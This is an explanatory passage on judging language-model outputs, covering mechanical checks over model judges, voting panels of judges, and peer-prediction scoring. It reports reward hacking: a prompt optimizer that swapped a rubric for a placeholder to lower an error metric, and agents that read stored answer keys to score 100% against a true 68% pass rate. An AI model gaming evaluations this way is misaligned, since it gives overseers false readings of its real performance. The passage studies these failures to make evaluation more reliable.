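Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a mechanical check should take precedence over a model judge's verdict. In the system he describes, one model repeatedly rewrites another model's prompt to improve that model's score. A model judge reviews each change, but a failed mechanical check blocks the change even if the judge approves it.

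Wahi adopted this rule after an early version rewarded a useless change. The model had replaced a code reviewer's whole rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The reviewer stopped giving ratings in the expected format, so the software filled in a default rating of 3 out of 5. Since 3 was closer to the average human rating than the reviewer's scattered 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

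Fixed rules can fail in other ways. One of Wahi's checks required the words a model extracted from a contract to overlap sufficiently with those a human reviewer had marked:

words in both ÷ words in either ≥ 0.5.

If the reviewer marked 40 words and the model correctly extracted the 15 that mattered, it would score 15/40 = 0.375 and fail. In another case, a wrong label in the answer key led the system to delete correct legal rules from a prompt. Agents found stored answer keys and scored 100% when their true pass rate was 68%. Wahi now adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

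He alone wrote the account, and it covers his own systems, so it shows how checks can fail but not how often they do. It also shows how hard it is to avoid references made by models. For 39 of his 54 code-quality tests, the reference score came from a model adjusted to match human ratings, because he would otherwise have had no benchmark.

### Panels of unlike models

A panel helps most when its members are about equally accurate and make unrelated errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are unrelated, but only 90% of the time when they always make the same errors. Leading models share many errors, so combining their votes improves accuracy less than the 97.2% figure suggests.

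Adding weaker judges reduces the overlap in errors but can make the vote worse. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors and only two possible verdicts. A simple majority vote is then right 86.8% of the time, less often than the best judge alone. Giving the best judge more weight wouldn't beat that judge either, because with ideal weights the vote would always match its verdict.

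The weaker judges can still show where the best one needs checking. Both disagree with it on 13% of questions, and it is wrong on about 38% of these, compared with 10% overall. If an expert settled just these questions, 94.9% of the final verdicts would be right. About half of the best judge's errors would remain, because at least one weaker judge agrees with each of them.

Each extra judge requires more computation, and Li and colleagues note in their survey of LLM judges that several rounds of discussion add more. The factor-of-two limit also applies if the panel's combined marks are no more accurate than the answers of the model under test.

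### Scoring without an answer key

Peer prediction scores models without an answer key or a judge of correctness. It comes from research on how to reward people for honest reports when nobody can check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models. An expert, which must be honest but can be a weak model, predicts one model's answer before and after seeing another model's answer. The model whose answer the expert saw scores well if that answer improves the prediction.

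For example, suppose the expert gives a 50% chance that model A will answer "yes". After reading model B's answer, the expert raises this to 80%, and A does answer "yes". One way to score B is to take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, which gives log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.68 bits. If B's answer had lowered the probability to 40%, B would score log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = −0.32 bits.

The method assumes that models that know the truth tend to give related answers, so an informative answer from one helps predict the others. The paper reports that the method resists deception by models much stronger than the expert. But the method needs several models and gives only relative scores, so it can't show what share of questions any of them got right.

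Shared errors are also a problem for this method, since it rewards answers that help the expert predict other models' answers. If most models make the same mistake, repeating it may help the expert more than the correct answer would. A weaker model that alone got the question right could then receive the lowest score, just as it would if a stronger model's wrong answer were the answer key.
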